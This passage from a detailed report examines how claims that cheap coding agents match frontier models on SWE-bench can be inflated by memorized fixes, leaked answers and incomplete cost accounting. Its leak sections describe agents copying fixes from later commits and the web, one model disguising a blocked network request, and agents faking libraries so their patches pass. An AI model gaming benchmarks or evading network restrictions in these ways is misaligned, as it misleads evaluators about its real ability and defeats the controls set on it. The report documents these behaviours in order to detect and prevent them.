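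The study came close to reproducing the published Verified scores for both of its small models that also appear in the preprints. Haiku 4.5 scored 72.6% against a published 73.3%, and Qwen3.6-27B scored 76.2% against 77.2%. The study could not reproduce five published figures, though most of its scores were close. One was Qwen3-Coder 480B's score on Verified, at 67.6% against 69.6%. The other four were on SWE-bench Pro, with shortfalls of 2.1 to 3.8 points.

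To get these results, Gupta and colleagues adapted the prompts and tools to each family of models, though not to individual tasks. Epoch AI warns that this kind of customization can turn into tuning for the benchmark and makes models harder to compare. The results are good evidence that the developers' scores are attainable, but someone who runs the same model in a generic harness may well get a lower score.

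A single failed reproduction can be misleading. The published score for GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, was 62.0%. Vals AI got 33.6% using default settings and mini-SWE-agent, while Gupta and colleagues got 64.6% using high reasoning effort and a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. The lower score fairly describes how the model did in Vals AI's setup, but it does not refute the published one.

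A failed reproduction means that the published description, as another team understood it, was not enough to get the same score. It does not prove that the authors made a mistake or made anything up. They are best placed to explain the difference, and until they do, a reader should not rely on the higher score when choosing a system.

Running a model with a well-established score in the same setup, as Raoof and colleagues did with SWE-agent-LM-32B, can also help narrow down the cause. If that model also scores too low, the setup is probably at fault. Comparing trajectories from the original and new runs can help too. Attempts that end in timeouts, cut-off answers or malformed commands suggest a problem with the harness or the provider. If the agent works normally but submits wrong patches for tasks that the original run solved, the model, its settings or the original scoring needs checking.

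## Benchmark solutions in the training data

A re-run can't show whether a model saw the answers in training, because the re-run uses the same trained model. Researchers call it contamination when a model's training data included benchmark tasks or their solutions. SWE-bench is especially exposed because its code, bug reports and fixes have been public for years. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) cites a 2024 study in which 94% of SWE-bench issues were older than the most common models' training cutoffs, the dates at which their training data ends.

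### What a model may have seen

A model may have seen only the project or the complete answer. For the Django username bug, the possibilities are:

| In the training data | Example | How it could help |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | The file with the faulty pattern | The model finds the right place sooner |
| Issue | The report about usernames that end in a line break | Very little, since the benchmark supplies this text anyway |
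| Discussion | Developers' comments, release notes | It may reveal requirements that the issue leaves out |
| Reference patch | The change from a dollar sign to `\Z` | The model can write the fix without working it out |

Training data can contain a benchmark solution even if nobody trains on SWE-bench itself. Later versions of Django contain the corrected pattern, so including a recent copy of the project is enough.

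OpenAI gives an example in which release notes probably helped GPT-5.2. The hidden tests for the task django-14725 need a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly require. GPT-5.2's reasoning included a guess that Django had added this parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2", and the correct version is 4.1.

The most direct test is to search the training data, but few companies publish theirs. The training data for StarCoder, an open model for code, is public. Xin Zhou and colleagues found 10.6% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks in it, according to a 2025 study cited by Prathifkumar and colleagues. For most models, researchers have to infer contamination from the output.

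### Why contamination can distort a tie

When both models in a comparison have seen the benchmark, the effect cancels out only if both gain equally. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave models the code that comes just before a fix and asked them to continue it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 12.1% of the Verified tasks, and the larger and newer Claude 4 Opus did so in 31.6%. If larger models generally memorize more, contamination helps the frontier model more, and a cheap system that ties with it on Verified might outperform it on new tasks.

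Extra attempts can have the opposite effect. Suppose a small model has partly memorized a fix and produces it in 20% of its attempts. With eight independent attempts, the chance that at least one contains the fix is 83%. The selector still has to pick that patch, but this may be easier if the same model does the judging and the patch resembles its training data. For nano, eight attempts seem to have produced nearly all the fixes it could generate. Sunkaraneni and colleagues report that doubling that to sixteen raised the oracle score only from 79.0% to 79.2%.

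If a system consults other models, benchmark solutions in their training data can reach it too. A consulted model that has memorized a fix can pass it on in what looks like ordinary advice.

Contamination also matters more on tasks with flawed tests, because a model that saw the reference patch may know a function name that the tests require but that isn't in the issue. OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to solve such tasks if they had seen them in training.

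### Asking for the reference patch

In February 2026, OpenAI reported a test in which GPT-5 prompted other models for details of Verified tasks. For each task, GPT-5 received the ID, description, reference patch and tests. It then had 15 turns to extract details from GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and it could change its approach after each answer. After every turn, a judge model rated how much new, task-specific information the answer contained. Because GPT-5 had the solution and could have revealed it, a second judge checked the strongest cases for hints. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the examples they published.

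GPT-5.2 received a task ID and part of a sentence saying that Django should not query its database when the username is missing. It named the correct file and function and gave the new condition, `if username is None or password is None`, although the hint did not mention passwords. OpenAI describes this as the exact reference patch, but GPT-5.2 put the condition before the code that looks for the username under another field name, while Django's developers put it after. GPT-5.2's version would therefore reject people who log in with that other field. The model had partly memorized the fix, and an agent could correct the error by running the existing tests.

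Claude Opus 4.5 received the ID of a task from the astronomy library Astropy and a short description of the behavior the developers removed. Its answer included the names of the file and method, a two-line comment quoted word for word, and the four lines of code below it. However, the reference patch printed by OpenAI only deletes these lines. They were already in the repository before the fix, and the prompt mentioned stopping the conversion they perform. The answer is strong evidence that the model had memorized the old code, but weaker evidence that it had memorized the fix.

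The clearest example is Gemini 3 Flash's response to the Django username task. The printed prompt contained only the task's ID and a request for the full text and patch. Gemini returned both changed lines correctly, with the right file and line numbers.

These examples show that all three models were trained on some of the benchmark's material. They do not show how much this raised the models' scores, because OpenAI does not say how many tasks each model could reproduce. A model that fails to reproduce a patch may still have been trained on benchmark material. A different prompt might get it to produce the patch, or the training might help it solve the task without enabling it to reproduce the patch.

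When a fix is short, a match may not show that the model saw the solution in training, because a good programmer may write the same line independently. About a third of the Verified tasks need changes to only one or two lines, and the completion test by Liang and colleagues counted a task as a match if a single passage matched. They did not run that test on other benchmarks, so nobody knows how many matches to expect from skill alone.

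Their second test includes such a comparison. They removed the functions that the reference patch changes and asked models to rewrite them from the issue, the function names and the rest of the file. They measured what share of the five-token sequences in the answer also appeared in the developers' version. For Claude 4 Opus, the overlap was 34.9% on Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on other popular Python projects.

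Since a fix usually changes only part of a function, high overlap could come from memorizing the old code. Liang and colleagues checked this by comparing each answer with both the old and the fixed function. On Verified, the Claude models' answers overlapped more with the fixed version, by roughly two to six percentage points. On the newer issues, six of the eight models gave answers closer to the old, faulty version. The models therefore seem to have memorized some of the Verified fixes as well as the code around them.

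In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each model the task ID and a small part of the issue, then revealed more of the issue round by round. Human judges looked for correct details that had not yet appeared in the prompt. Every model showed clear evidence of exposure on more than 65% of the Verified tasks, and on more than 18% it recalled parts of the patch or the tests. The 65% figure includes tasks where the model only named an affected file or symbol, which it can sometimes infer from the issue.

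### Naming the file from the issue alone

Before fixing a bug, a programmer has to find the right file. To test whether models already knew which file that was, Liang and colleagues gave ten of them only the issue text and the name of the repository, not the code. The models named a correct file for 60% to 76% of the Verified tasks, with OpenAI's o3 scoring highest.

Some issues mention the file, so that result is less surprising than it looks. Without those issues, the range falls to 50% to 70%. A developer who knows Django could also guess that a username validator is in a file called `validators.py`. The evidence for memorization comes from comparing these scores with scores on similar tasks that the model is less likely to have seen.

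The models scored 31% to 50% by the same measure on newer issues from the same projects, and 31% to 47% on issues from other popular projects. These ranges are nearly the same, so familiarity with the 12 SWE-bench projects alone doesn't explain the high scores on Verified. But the newer issues date mostly from after SWE-bench was assembled, not from after the models' training cutoffs, so some may also have been in the training data.

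Prathifkumar and colleagues ran a similar test with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They compared Verified with BeetleBox, a collection of bugs from which they took 500 issues in five other Python projects, and with tasks from two months of SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding new issues. They ran each test with and without a list of the repository's files. These are the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

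| Tasks | Issue only: all files correct | Issue only: at least one | With file list: all files correct | With file list: at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 63.2% | 71.0% | 73.0% | 82.4% |
| BeetleBox | 12.0% | 44.6% | 17.6% | 59.8% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 19.3% | 38.5% | 44.0% | 81.7% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 8.0% | 30.0% | 22.0% | 70.0% |

The paper emphasizes the large gaps in the columns for all files, but those columns also depend on how many files each fix changes, because it is harder to name four files than one. The columns for at least one file are more informative. With a file list, the model did about as well on the January 2025 tasks as on Verified, so the issues in the two sets were probably about equally clear. Without the list, it did almost twice as well on Verified, apparently because it had already learned the file paths in those projects.

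A model's knowledge of Django is useful to a team that wants it to fix bugs in Django. But most buyers have private code that no model has seen, and Epoch AI notes that possible contamination makes it less certain that results on SWE-bench Verified carry over to closed-source code. This test alone can't distinguish knowledge of a project from knowledge of a particular fix.

### Tasks from after the training cutoff

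A model can't have memorized a fix that didn't exist when its training data ended, so researchers can compare its scores on tasks from before and after that cutoff. SWE-rebench dates its tasks, which makes this comparison possible.

In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of the Verified tasks but only 17.3% of 110 SWE-rebench tasks from after the model's release. Contamination could explain some of this difference, but the newer tasks may also be harder. They come from different projects and didn't go through the human review that removed unclear issues from Verified.

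Checking a claimed match requires testing both systems on the same new tasks. If they tie again, the original tie did not depend on memorized answers. If the frontier model scores higher, contamination may have helped the cheap system on the old tasks, but the new tasks may also be hard enough to reveal a difference in ability that the old ones didn't.

Testing on new tasks has practical limits. With 110 tasks and scores near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between two systems is about 13 points, unless the researchers compare them task by task. The tasks also don't stay new, so a set from March 2026 that is a fair test for GPT-5.4-mini may be in the training data of a model released a year later.

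### Rewriting the repository

Instead of finding new tasks, Chen and colleagues changed the old ones so that memorized details would be less useful. Their system makes four kinds of changes:

1. It rewords the issue while keeping its meaning.
2. It renames the project's files, functions and classes consistently. For example, `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite` everywhere.
3. It changes the order of functions and classes within files.
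4. It rewrites the code around the bug in a different form that behaves the same way.

For the last two changes, they ran the tests to check that everything that worked before still worked and that the bug was still there. Reviewers also inspected 100 random tasks for each kind of change. After the agent finished, the system translated its patch back into the original names and scored it with the usual tests. Each task appeared in three differently altered versions, and the results are averages:

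| Model | Original tasks | All four changes | Drop (points) | Increase in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 | 161% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 | 255% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 | 254% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 | 136% |

Gemini's drop is not comparable with the others, because the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorization.

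Renaming had the largest effect. Alone, it lowered the other three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2.0. For GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek, over 80% of the additional steps were for exploring the repository rather than editing or testing. On one Django task, an agent took 217 steps instead of 37 to produce the same patch.

Contamination may also affect two models differently. In the same results, GPT-5.4-mini scored 2.2 points higher than GPT-5.1 on the original tasks and 0.6 points lower on the altered ones. Both differences are too small to rank the models, but a claimed match often depends on differences of this size.

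The higher token use affects cost claims. If an agent's model learned Django's code in training, the agent needs fewer steps there than in an unfamiliar project. A cost per task measured on Verified may therefore underestimate the cost on a company's own code.

The main objection is that renaming may make the task harder for any programmer. For example, replacing `QuerySet` with `LedgerSuite` swaps a name that describes what the class does for one that suggests accounting. To test this, Chen and colleagues made the same changes to the 110 SWE-rebench tasks. GPT-5.4-mini solved 17.3% of the tasks both before and after the changes, but used 22% more input tokens after them. They conclude that the changes do not make tasks intrinsically harder.

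This control is too small to settle the question, because the model solved only 19 of the 110 tasks. A drop in the same proportion as on Verified would have been four or five tasks, which is hard to tell from chance. The control also covers only one model. GPT-5.4-mini's 46.8% on the original tasks is low, since Vals AI measured 69.8% for the smaller GPT-5.4 nano in the same harness. Chen and colleagues used default settings, and the drop might be different for a model that reasons longer.

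### Private tasks

Code that was never public offers better protection, which is why part of SWE-bench Pro uses private code from start-ups. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a newer benchmark built from companies' production code. In one task, an agent has to correct the tax on invoices, accounting for exempt customers and an outside tax service. The best of eight model-harness combinations, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, solved 38.8% of the benchmark's tasks.

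Real-SWE has only ten tasks, so even with eight attempts at each, its scores are weak evidence of performance on other tasks. The tasks also differ from the bug fixes in Verified, so the low scores don't measure contamination. Because the code is private, outsiders can't check whether the tests are fair. Running the benchmark also means sending its tasks to the companies that host the models and trusting those companies not to train on them.

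Public benchmarks can reduce the risk but not remove it. When OpenAI applied its questioning method to the public part of SWE-bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases than on Verified, and no model produced a complete reference patch word for word. But Ganhotra reports that OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 included a note about evidence of memorization on Pro. Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4.7 included a similar note covering Verified, Pro and a multilingual version. *AgentSeal*, an outside audit, examines whether Pro's tasks and patches are publicly available. It notes that availability makes contamination possible but does not prove that any model memorized a task.

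### Checks on a closed model

An outsider can't search a closed model's training data for benchmark solutions. Some other methods need the probability the model assigns to each token of a known solution, which commercial services generally don't provide. The remaining tests need only ordinary access to the model.

Asking the model to name files is the cheapest test. The Verified issues average about 450 tokens, and Liang and colleagues limited most answers to 2,048 tokens, so all 500 questions would cost less than $6 at Haiku's list prices. Asking for reference patches costs little more if each task gets only one prompt. Testing on new or rewritten tasks requires full agent runs, so it costs at least as much per task as the original evaluation. Chen and colleagues have released their code, so an outsider doesn't have to build the rewriting system.

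Readers can also use the first two tests to exclude every task for which either model recalls the patch, then compare the scores on the rest. Solutions to some of the remaining tasks may still be in the training data, and those tasks may be harder than average. But if a tie disappears without the recalled tasks, it deserves less trust.

None of these studies tested Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4 nano, and neither preprint provides the missing evidence. Ghanta and Paladugu acknowledge that contamination "remains a concern" but describe no test for it in that discussion. They say that using Verified partly reduces the problem. That claim is doubtful because OpenAI selected the Verified tasks for clarity, not newness, and the models that Liang and colleagues tested generally did best at naming files on those tasks. Ghanta and Paladugu also cite SWE-rebench, whose newer tasks would have allowed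 a better check.

OpenAI published its evidence a month after the Haiku preprint appeared. The evidence covers the comparison model, Claude Opus 4.5, and one of the advisers, Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Gemini could in principle have given Haiku the memorized Django username fix during a consultation. A reader with the consultation logs could check whether an adviser gave a solution that it could not have worked out from the question.

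The nano preprint appeared three months after OpenAI's report, but its main text does not mention contamination. Sunkaraneni and colleagues did not use nano in their experiments on mathematics and other tasks, so those results do not show how much of nano's Verified score comes from memorized fixes. Running nano with the same selector on recent SWE-rebench tasks, alongside Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking, would test whether the match holds on tasks that neither model could have memorized.

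## Answers within reach during the test

An answer leak occurs when a system can find the solution, or information that gives it away, during the test. A model can then copy a fix it had never seen before. Contamination stays with the model in every test, but a leak is in the environment, so researchers can remove it by running the same model again in a cleaner one.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls this "solution contamination" and notes that it can affect even tasks newer than the model. Using new tasks therefore protects against memorized answers, but an agent may still be able to look the answers up.

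### Where an agent can find the answer

Every SWE-bench task comes from a bug that developers have already fixed, so the solution exists in several places:

- **Later history.** Developers track changes with a program called Git, which stores each saved change as a "commit". If the makers of a benchmark copy a whole repository and rewind it to the moment before the fix, the later commits may still be in the files.
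- **The internet.** GitHub has the original pull request, and newer releases of the software contain the fix. Some websites also copy the benchmark itself, including its hidden tests.
- **Installed software.** Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes a task about jq, a program for processing data. The container had a copy of jq from after the fix, so the agent could not reproduce the bug. It inferred that someone had already solved the problem, which pushed it toward searching for the solution.
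- **The task description.** Issue discussions sometimes contain the fix. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired or removed 22 of Pro's 731 public tasks mainly because the instructions gave away details of the solution or the tests. One told the agent which block of code to change in which function. The line between a requirement and a giveaway is not always clear, and their engineers rejected 26 other reports of this fault.

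Ghanta and Paladugu chose between finished patches by their hidden-test results. That also uses the answer, but the researchers use it, not the agent.

### The IQuest-Coder-V1 case

On 1 January 2026, IQuestLab, the AI research division of the Beijing hedge fund Ubiquant, released the IQuest-Coder-V1 family of open-weight coding models. IQuestLab reported that the largest model, with 40 billion parameters, scored 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified, slightly above the 80.9% that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5.

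IQuestLab's model beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 because the agent had looked up later commits containing the fixes. On the programmers' forum Hacker News, one reader had asked how a model of this size could do so well, and another had suspected that test data had got into its training data. Readers found the lookups in the trajectories IQuestLab had published. A SWE-bench maintainer replied that the team had already corrected this in its containers and told evaluators to use the latest ones.

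IQuestLab reran the evaluation in the official environment and published a corrected score of 76.2%. AiCybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1* (2026), a review dated 4 January, already includes the correction and attributes the error to outdated containers that left later commits accessible. IQuestLab's project page, *IQuest-Coder-V1*, gives the corrected score, the evaluation code and complete trajectories, but its text does not mention the earlier score.

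The score fell from 407 solved tasks to 381, a drop of 26 tasks, or 5.2 points. The agent may have looked up more than 26 fixes, including some for bugs it could also solve alone, so the drop doesn't measure how many it copied. Part of the drop could also be chance. Two single runs of the same system can easily differ by four points, though 5.2 points is more than chance would usually produce.

A new environment can also change scores for reasons unrelated to leaks. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) describes an update to a benchmark of 113 programming tasks. The developers had searched the original projects and found no existing solutions that an agent could have copied. After they changed the environment and repaired some tasks, the scores of ten model configurations still changed by −3.8 to +9.1 points.

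The corrected IQuest score also does not rule out memorized solutions. According to *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026), the training data includes commits from public repositories, although the team says it removed overlaps with common benchmarks.

### How often agents look up the fix

In late 2025, CAISI searched its logs of models including o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on 498 Verified tasks, with one attempt per task. The agents had internet access to install software. An AI tool flagged suspicious passages, and people confirmed each successful case. Only o3 solved any tasks by reading newer code, and only two. Claude Opus 4 saw some later commits, but never the fix for the bug it was working on. CAISI warns that its tool may have missed cases.

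Studies of newer models on SWE-bench Pro found many more cases. ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026) reports an analysis by the company Datacurve, which found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 took the fix from the project's history in more than 12% of the attempts it reviewed. Most models did not take fixes from the history.

Jain, who published his study with the coding-tool company Cursor, found the highest rate. An AI auditor read 731 trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting. The auditor saw the task and everything the agent did, but not whether the patch passed, so the result could not influence its judgment. In 57% of the trajectories, the agent found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the project's history. In 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had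 retrieved the fix instead of working it out.

Dan and colleagues found much less of this with the newer Claude Opus 5. With the network open, the model contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 attempts (5.0%) and downloaded the repository that the task came from in 25.

These rates are not directly comparable, so a reader cannot subtract one study's rate from another team's score. The studies used different models, harnesses and containers, and an agent that contacts a code site has not necessarily copied a fix. The prompt matters too, since Jain saw more attempts to find the answer when it told the agent to keep working without stopping.

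Training may encourage this behavior. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes training agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it succeeds and makes it more likely to repeat what it did. On one set of tasks, agents exploited exposed solutions in 12.3% of all attempts but in 42.8% of the rewarded ones. The researchers then removed the leaks they had found and protected the test files.

### How much the answers add to a score

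Jain also ran several models in a stricter harness, which hid the project's history and blocked most of the internet. Some of the results are below, including those for Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5. SWE-bench Multilingual is a version of the benchmark with tasks in several programming languages.

| Benchmark | Model | Standard harness | Strict harness | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
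| Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| Multilingual | GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

Cursor has a stake in these results because the post also recommends its private benchmark. But Cursor reports the largest drop on Pro for its own model, which makes the results more credible.

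Copying a fix does not always change the result, because the agent might have solved the task anyway. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 87.1% of the Pro tasks and retrieved the fix in 63% of those successes, or about 55% of all tasks, but its score fell by only 14 points in the strict harness. Similarly, Dan and colleagues found that one frontier model copied fixes from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved, and it still solved 237 of them with GitHub blocked.

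The drop is only an estimate of what the leaks contributed, because a strict harness may also stop an agent from reading documentation that a developer would normally use, and some results change by chance. Dan and colleagues cite another team's repaired version of Pro, in which 186 of one model's passes became failures when leaks were blocked and 15 of its failures became passes. Those 15 give a rough idea of how many results change for other reasons.

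Leaked answers can make two models look tied when they aren't, or hide a real tie. On Multilingual, Composer 2.5 and GPT-5.4 were only 0.15 points apart in the standard harness, but GPT-5.4 led by 3.6 points in the strict harness. Chance could explain much of that lead.

As with memorized fixes, making several attempts gives a system more chances to produce a leaked answer. A selector that only reads the patches cannot detect that one is a copy, and may well pick it because it is correct.

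### Closing the leaks

The simplest defense is to remove the later history, as Epoch AI does before each attempt. The SWE-bench team now removes it from the official containers too and, according to Jain, did further cleanup in early 2026. But old copies of the containers remain in use, and Jain's copies predated the fix. For Pro, CAIS hid the history in its own version and warned that the official images in Harbor, a framework for running agent tests, might still be unpatched. A preprint should therefore say which container version it used.

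Researchers also need to restrict network access, and some restrict it more than others. CAIS blocks a list of GitHub addresses, which leaves the rest of the web open. Jain's strict harness blocks everything except the services programmers use to install software packages. Even those can leak answers. CAISI found that o3 had installed the latest version of a library and read the corrected code. Dan and colleagues allow a connection only to the service that runs the model. In one of their runs, Gemini disguised a request for a software package as traffic to that service, but the harness refused it.

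Running the tests in a clean environment, rather than in the container where the agent worked, prevents changes outside the patch from affecting the result. Dan and colleagues found that some agents made a fake version of a library they needed but couldn't download. Their patches passed in the agent's container but failed when the researchers applied them to a fresh copy of the project. Clean scoring does not catch a copied fix, because the copy is correct and passes in any environment.

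The last defense is to search the trajectories for leaks that the other defenses missed. In *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the company Poolside reports that all four agent benchmarks it used could leak answers through the history or web searches. It removed the history from the affected containers, then had an AI judge check every evaluation run of its two models, with some manual review, and found no significant cheating. A preprint can describe such checks in one paragraph.

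### What a reader can tell from the trajectories

Readers could find the IQuest error because trajectories include the agent's commands and their output. The final patch alone would not have been enough, since a copied fix can be identical to one the agent worked out.

Comparing submitted patches with the developers' fixes can still reveal extreme cases. In November 2025, the SWE-bench team (2025) checked how often submitted patches contained the developers' entire fix word for word, ignoring comments and changes to other files. On Verified, the average was 6.7%, or about 34 of the 500 tasks, and the highest normal rate was 13%. The team said it would ask for an explanation of any rate above 20%.

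This check could easily have missed IQuest. If the agent had copied 26 fixes exactly, on top of an average 34 matches, its rate would have been 12%. The check can also raise false alarms. The Honeycomb submission had a rate of 78.7%, but its file contained patches for 2,236 tasks instead of 500. For the 500 tasks that counted, the rate was 3.2%. The other patches probably included the developers' fixes by mistake.

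Spot checks can miss rare cheating, as CAISI warns. If look-ups occurred in 26 of 500 trajectories, a random sample of ten would have a 58% chance of containing none. One Hacker News commenter argued that IQuestLab's researchers would have noticed the problem if they had looked at a single output, but that depends on how common the look-ups were. CAISI suggests using AI tools to review large numbers of trajectories. A simple text search for commands that read later commits or contact code sites can cover every trajectory, although it will miss less obvious routes.

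If the authors release no trajectories, a reader cannot tell how much of the score came from retrieved answers. Retrieved answers do not suggest misconduct, because an agent can look up fixes without its developers knowing. The next best evidence is a description of the test environment. If the authors removed the repository's later history and cut off network access, they closed the main routes to the answers. If they mention neither step, the score may be too high by an unknown amount, and an independent run in a clean environment is better evidence.

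For the Haiku preprint, a reader would need to search the consultation logs as well as the trajectories, because the advisers run outside the container. Even if the container had no network access, an adviser with web search could find the fix and pass it to Haiku. For the nano preprint, a full search would cover all eight attempts at each task, or 4,000 trajectories, because the selector could have chosen any of them.

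CAIS tested two of the models in the nano preprint on Pro after hiding the history and blocking GitHub. GPT-5.4 nano scored 52.1% in OpenAI's harness, compared with a published 52.4%, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51.4%, compared with a published 51.6%. Neither model seems to have needed leaked answers to reach its published score on Pro, but these tests do not show whether either had access to leaked answers in its runs on Verified.

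## Which calls and tokens the reported cost includes

A claimed saving depends on the cost of both the cheap setup and the comparison model. Authors may take each from a provider's bill, calculate it from logged tokens, or estimate it from someone else's results. These methods can give very different figures for the same run, so a reader needs to know which calls the authors counted and what price they applied to each kind of token.

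### The cost formula

The cost of one model call has four parts:

cost of a call = uncached input × input price + cache reads × read price + cache writes × write price + output × output price

A cache write stores text with the provider, and a cache read reuses it in a later call. The cost per task is the total cost of all calls divided by the number of tasks, solved or not. If the system uses several models, each has its own prices.

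For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic charges $1 per million tokens of uncached input, $0.10 for cache reads and $5 for output. Cache writes cost $1.25 for five-minute storage and $2 for one-hour storage. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 nano* page lists $0.20 for input, $0.02 for cached input and $1.25 for output.

The invented 65-step Haiku attempt from the beginning shows how much caching matters. If the provider stores each piece of text once for five minutes and the agent never waits longer than that, the attempt costs 42 cents:

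| Kind of token | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input, written to the cache | 69,000 | $1.25 | $0.09 |
| Repeated input, read from the cache | 2,336,000 | $0.10 | $0.23 |
| Output | 19,500 | $5.00 | $0.10 |

Without caching, the same attempt would cost $2.50, or six times as much. With caching, the repeated input is billed at a tenth of the normal price but is still the largest item. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) reports the same pattern in real runs of Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's own harness, where cache reads made up 58% of the cost, output 25% and cache writes 17%.

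The discount also differs between models. Anthropic charges a tenth of the input price for cache reads on most of its models, but only a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2. Fable therefore costs eight times as much as Haiku 4.5 for uncached input ($8 against $1) but only twice as much for cached input ($0.20 against $0.10). Most of an agent's input is cached, so a small model's price advantage can be much less than the difference in uncached input prices.

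### What the figure may leave out

A cost can be correct for the calls it covers and still omit much of the work. These are the usual omissions:

| Left out | How it happens |
|---|---|
| Rejected attempts | The system makes eight attempts, but the authors price only the one it submits |
| Judging | Separate calls grade or compare the patches |
| Consulted models | Another company bills for the advice |
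| Retries | The harness restarts a task after an error |
| Unsolved tasks | The authors average the cost over successes only |
| Hidden reasoning | The provider bills for text that the log does not contain |
| Development runs | The authors tried other prompts, models or settings first |

Unsolved tasks can account for most of the bill, because a stuck agent often keeps working until it reaches a limit. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks, 83% to 99% of each model's budget went to tasks it never solved. GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $101 on a solved task and $664 on an unsolved one. Dividing its total cost by the number of tasks it solved gives $838, so averaging only the solved tasks would give about an eighth of the real cost.

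Retries and crashed runs are harder to find because they may leave no usage record. Arjmandi planned 800 runs, but retries brought the log to 891 entries. On the Anthropic account, 58 runs recorded no tokens. The account balance fell by $989, but the cost calculated from the recorded tokens was only $701. On the OpenAI account, where only six runs had no record, the calculated cost was within 4% of the money spent. A preprint that compares its calculated cost with the provider's bill gives readers a good way to detect missing calls.

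Authors can reasonably leave development runs out of the cost per task, because someone who adopts the finished setup does not have to repeat them. But a team that has to adapt the setup to its own code may face similar costs. In Arjmandi's study, the main experiment accounted for about $1,400 of an estimated $2,300 total. Most of the rest went on a screening round to choose the tasks.

An omission does little harm if the paper discloses it. *StateHarness* (2026), which describes a system for long coding projects, does not fully count the tokens from its diagnostic sessions, so it calls its figures "recorded token usage" instead of total cost. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026) recommends that authors report the billed cost, all four kinds of tokens, the retries and failures, and the rule for excluding any of them.

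### Token counts that differ from the bill

Even a complete log can give the wrong cost, because harnesses and software packages count tokens differently. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) describes three conventions. The first counts all input in full every time the harness sends it, the second counts each piece of text once, and the third counts repeated input at a tenth. The invented Haiku attempt would count as 2.4 million tokens under the first, 89,000 under the second and 322,000 under the third. If a preprint reports "tokens per task" without naming the convention, the figure could be any of these.

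Arjmandi had to correct a mistake of this kind in a study that compared the harnesses Anthropic and OpenAI make for their own models with a neutral one, on the same 80 tasks. Anthropic's interface excludes cached tokens from its input count. The neutral harness includes them, but Arjmandi's program added them again. For a run with 1,000 input tokens, of which 900 were cache reads and 50 were cache writes, it recorded 1,950. Because of a second error, the program also charged for cache writes twice.

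The program overstated the neutral harness's cost by a factor of roughly five to eight. The first version of the paper, from August 2026, reported that the neutral harness cost 2.6 times as much per solved task with Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.8 times as much with GPT-5.5. Arjmandi withdrew those ratios in September and replaced them with 1.3 to 1.6 for Opus and 1.2 for GPT-5.5. It is still uncertain whether the neutral harness cost more with Opus at all, because the records don't show how much of the unrecorded spending belongs to each harness.

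Harnesses can also undercount output tokens. nilenso's *Checking my model vibes against SWE-Bench Pro* notes that SWE-Agent's output counter includes the model's messages but not the arguments of its tool calls, which contain much of the code an agent writes. The published trajectories also omit hidden reasoning, so readers can't recover those tokens from them. When Anthropic's Claude Code harness gave incomplete output counts for other companies' models, *NatureBench* (2026) estimated their output from the visible text at four characters per token, which would miss any reasoning left out of the log.

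Some harnesses give too little detail to apply the formula. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) could get only a combined total of input and output tokens from the harness Goose. *ShellBench* (2026) had to estimate which tokens came from the cache and warns that its estimates probably don't match the providers' actual caching.

Even accurate token totals are a poor substitute for cost. nilenso compared GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 616 SWE-bench Pro tasks that both attempted. On the typical task, Sonnet used 1.15 times as many tokens but cost 6.33 times as much.

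### The nano preprint: about $1.25 per task

Sunkaraneni and colleagues include both the rejected attempts and the judging in their costs. They did not take the figures from bills but modeled them from measured token use. These are the main settings, all with the same eight attempts:

| Setup | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 68.4% | $0.112 |
| Eight attempts, random choice | 68.4% | $0.899 |
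| One comparison vote per pair | 75.5% | $0.969 |
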